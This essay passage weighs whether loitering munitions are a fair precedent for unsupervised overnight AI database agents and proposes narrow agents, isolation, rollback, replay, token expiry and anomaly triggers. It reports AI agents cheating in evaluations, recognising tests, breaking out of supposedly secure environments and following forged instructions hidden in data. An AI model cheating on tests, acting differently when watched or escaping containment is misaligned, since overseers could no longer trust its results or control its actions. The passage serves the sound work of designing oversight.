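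Small differences in the table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, which is a reason for some caution. The gap between the top and bottom scores is much too large to be explained by statistical uncertainty or Gray Swan's business interests. A good score here is also weak evidence about other dangers, since the Gemini 4 models did worse than the leaders on cheating but were among the best at resisting forged instructions.

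The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion by other means. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives the figures for security tasks, where five earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic each tried to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of their 475 runs. The institute cautions that such behaviour doesn't imply a human-like intention to deceive.

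The lowest of these rates are no worse than the invented munition's 5% chance of mistaking a civilian radar for a target, so agents don't necessarily fail more often than weapons. But the munition has one known way of failing, which the commander can plan for by choosing a box with few civilian radars. By contrast, nobody had listed deleting another team's file as a way an agent might fail. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) also describes signs that some models recognise tests, and this weakens any approval based on tested behaviour. Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* raised the same concern about military systems in 2025, because plans for responsible military AI depend heavily on testing.

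### Making the agent more like a munition

Defenders of the precedent can reasonably reply that few actions, checkable limits and a fixed task are features of a deployment, so a company can create them. Suppose the engineer gives the overnight agent only the job of labelling pairs of records "same", "different" or "unsure". In the morning, an ordinary program merges the pairs labelled "same" whose dates of birth match.

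| Feature | Radar munition | General database agent | Narrow database agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Attack a signal or ignore it | Any sequence of permitted requests | Choose one of three labels |
| Checkable limits | Position, time and signal | Tools and records, but not the meaning of "obsolete" | Number of pairs and the three labels |
| Effects | One explosion | Errors that other systems may copy | A list that nothing uses before morning |
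| Task | Fixed at launch | Interpreted again at each step | Fixed before the start |
| Tested behaviour | Firings at real and decoy radars | A sample of past jobs | 300 pairs with known answers |

Text hidden in an address field could now cause a wrong label, but it couldn't cause the customer list to be sent anywhere. The model will still make mistakes because it has to interpret the evidence for each pair. Those mistakes are of a known kind, and the engineer can count them.

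Conversely, a loitering munition given a language model and an order to attack "whatever threatens our aircraft" would lose most of the features that made the original tolerable, even though it carried the same warhead.

A narrow agent can't redesign the tables, notice that a supplier has changed its address format, or do anything else the engineer didn't foresee. Davidovic argues that the same abilities that make agents useful displace human judgment, and a company that removes them gives up much of what it paid for. The company can keep some of the benefit by having a general agent propose rules in the afternoon, while the engineer is there to challenge them, and a narrow agent apply them at night.

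### What software can do that a weapon can't

A company also has options that no commander has with a munition, most obviously isolation. The agent can make 2,000 changes to a copy of the database in a closed environment connected only to the model, and the company can put the results into use after somebody has checked them. Isolation can fail. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside companies from supposedly secure internal environments. For a nightly tidying job, isolation would still prevent most accidents.

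A company can often roll back a database to the previous night's state within an hour, but a military can't roll back the destruction of a radar. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, provides some evidence on how often rollback is enough.

| Harm | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| No real damage | 40.7% |
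| Recoverable loss | 38.1% |
| Real cost to recover | 17.1% |
| Irreversible or critical | 3.4% |

Almost four fifths of the reported incidents did no damage or damage that the user could recover from, though nobody has verified these reports, an AI model sorted them, and people don't post about every failure. The 3.4% still amounts to 121 cases, and restoring a backup can't unsend an email or take back a file that somebody else has already copied.

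Replay means running the same model again on the stored inputs, including the agent's memory, to see whether a mistake repeats and what would have prevented it. The engineer should do this several times, because a language model may give different answers to the same input.

Someone first has to find the step worth replaying. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes HackBench, a test of this that Meta's researchers built. It contains 169 logs of research agents that cheated, including 41 genuine cases and 128 in which the researchers inserted the cheating. The median log is over a million characters long, and typically only one command in a log is a cheat. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 at identifying the cheating commands. A model would score about that if it found 65% of them and 65% of the commands it flagged were cheats.

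Human reviewers help, but they can check only the cases that the software shows them. NIST, the American standards agency, had people confirm each successful case of cheating that its log-reading tool found, and still warned that the tool could have missed others. A company doesn't always need to identify the exact command, because if it knows that a run went wrong, it can discard the whole run and start again from the copy.

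A general AI agent can also usually pause without much harm. A munition falls if it stops flying, whereas software can save its state, wait nine hours and continue. An agent that is fighting an intruder can't wait, but most office work can.

Finally, an office agent's link to its overseers usually works, so a dead connection is a good reason to stop, whereas silence is normal for a jammed munition and conveys no information. The company can also let the agent ask questions during the day and leave only the work that raises few of them for the night. This reply is probably the most important one, because it means the company may not have to imitate the armed forces at all. A commander accepts a weapon out of contact because there is no alternative, but the engineer could start the job in the morning, when people are available to answer questions.

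### Which devices carry over

Expiry carries over to general agents almost unchanged, because it doesn't depend on any of the features they lack. The database rejects an expired token regardless of how the agent has interpreted its task, what text it has read or how well it did in tests. Expiry was never a complete protection, since a scheduled task can still run after the token expires.

Limits on which objects an AI agent can act on, what it can do to them and under what conditions still work if software outside the model enforces them. Unlike a munition's commander, though, the engineer also has to consider where the data goes next, for example by holding back the nightly transfer to the billing system until someone has looked at the merges.

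Lost contact is the danger sign for a weapon, but an agent may be in most danger when it is receiving plenty of messages and one of them is forged. Its default should therefore also start when something unusual happens, such as a request to send data to a new address, a run of refusals or twice the expected number of merges. Ordinary code should detect these events, because an agent that has misread its task may see no reason to ask. The company can make the trigger sensitive because pausing an agent does little harm, whereas a trigger that sensitive would be reckless for a ship's air defences.

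Records also need to be complete enough for a replay, hidden from other agents, and short or well sorted enough for someone to find one bad command among hundreds. Approval before use carries over only in part, because a test of the general agent covers a small sample of what it might do. A company can approve the narrow agent with some confidence, but it can approve the general agent only for particular jobs.

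Limiting an agent's purpose fails when the limit exists only in words. Armed forces didn't rely on the munition understanding why it was attacking radars. A database agent told to "make customer records accurate and easy to find" has to interpret that purpose as an officer would, but without an officer's incentives to get it right. The instruction is still worth writing down because a clear one prevents some mistakes. But the engineer shouldn't count it as a limit, and should grant only permissions that would keep the harm tolerable if the agent misread the instruction completely.
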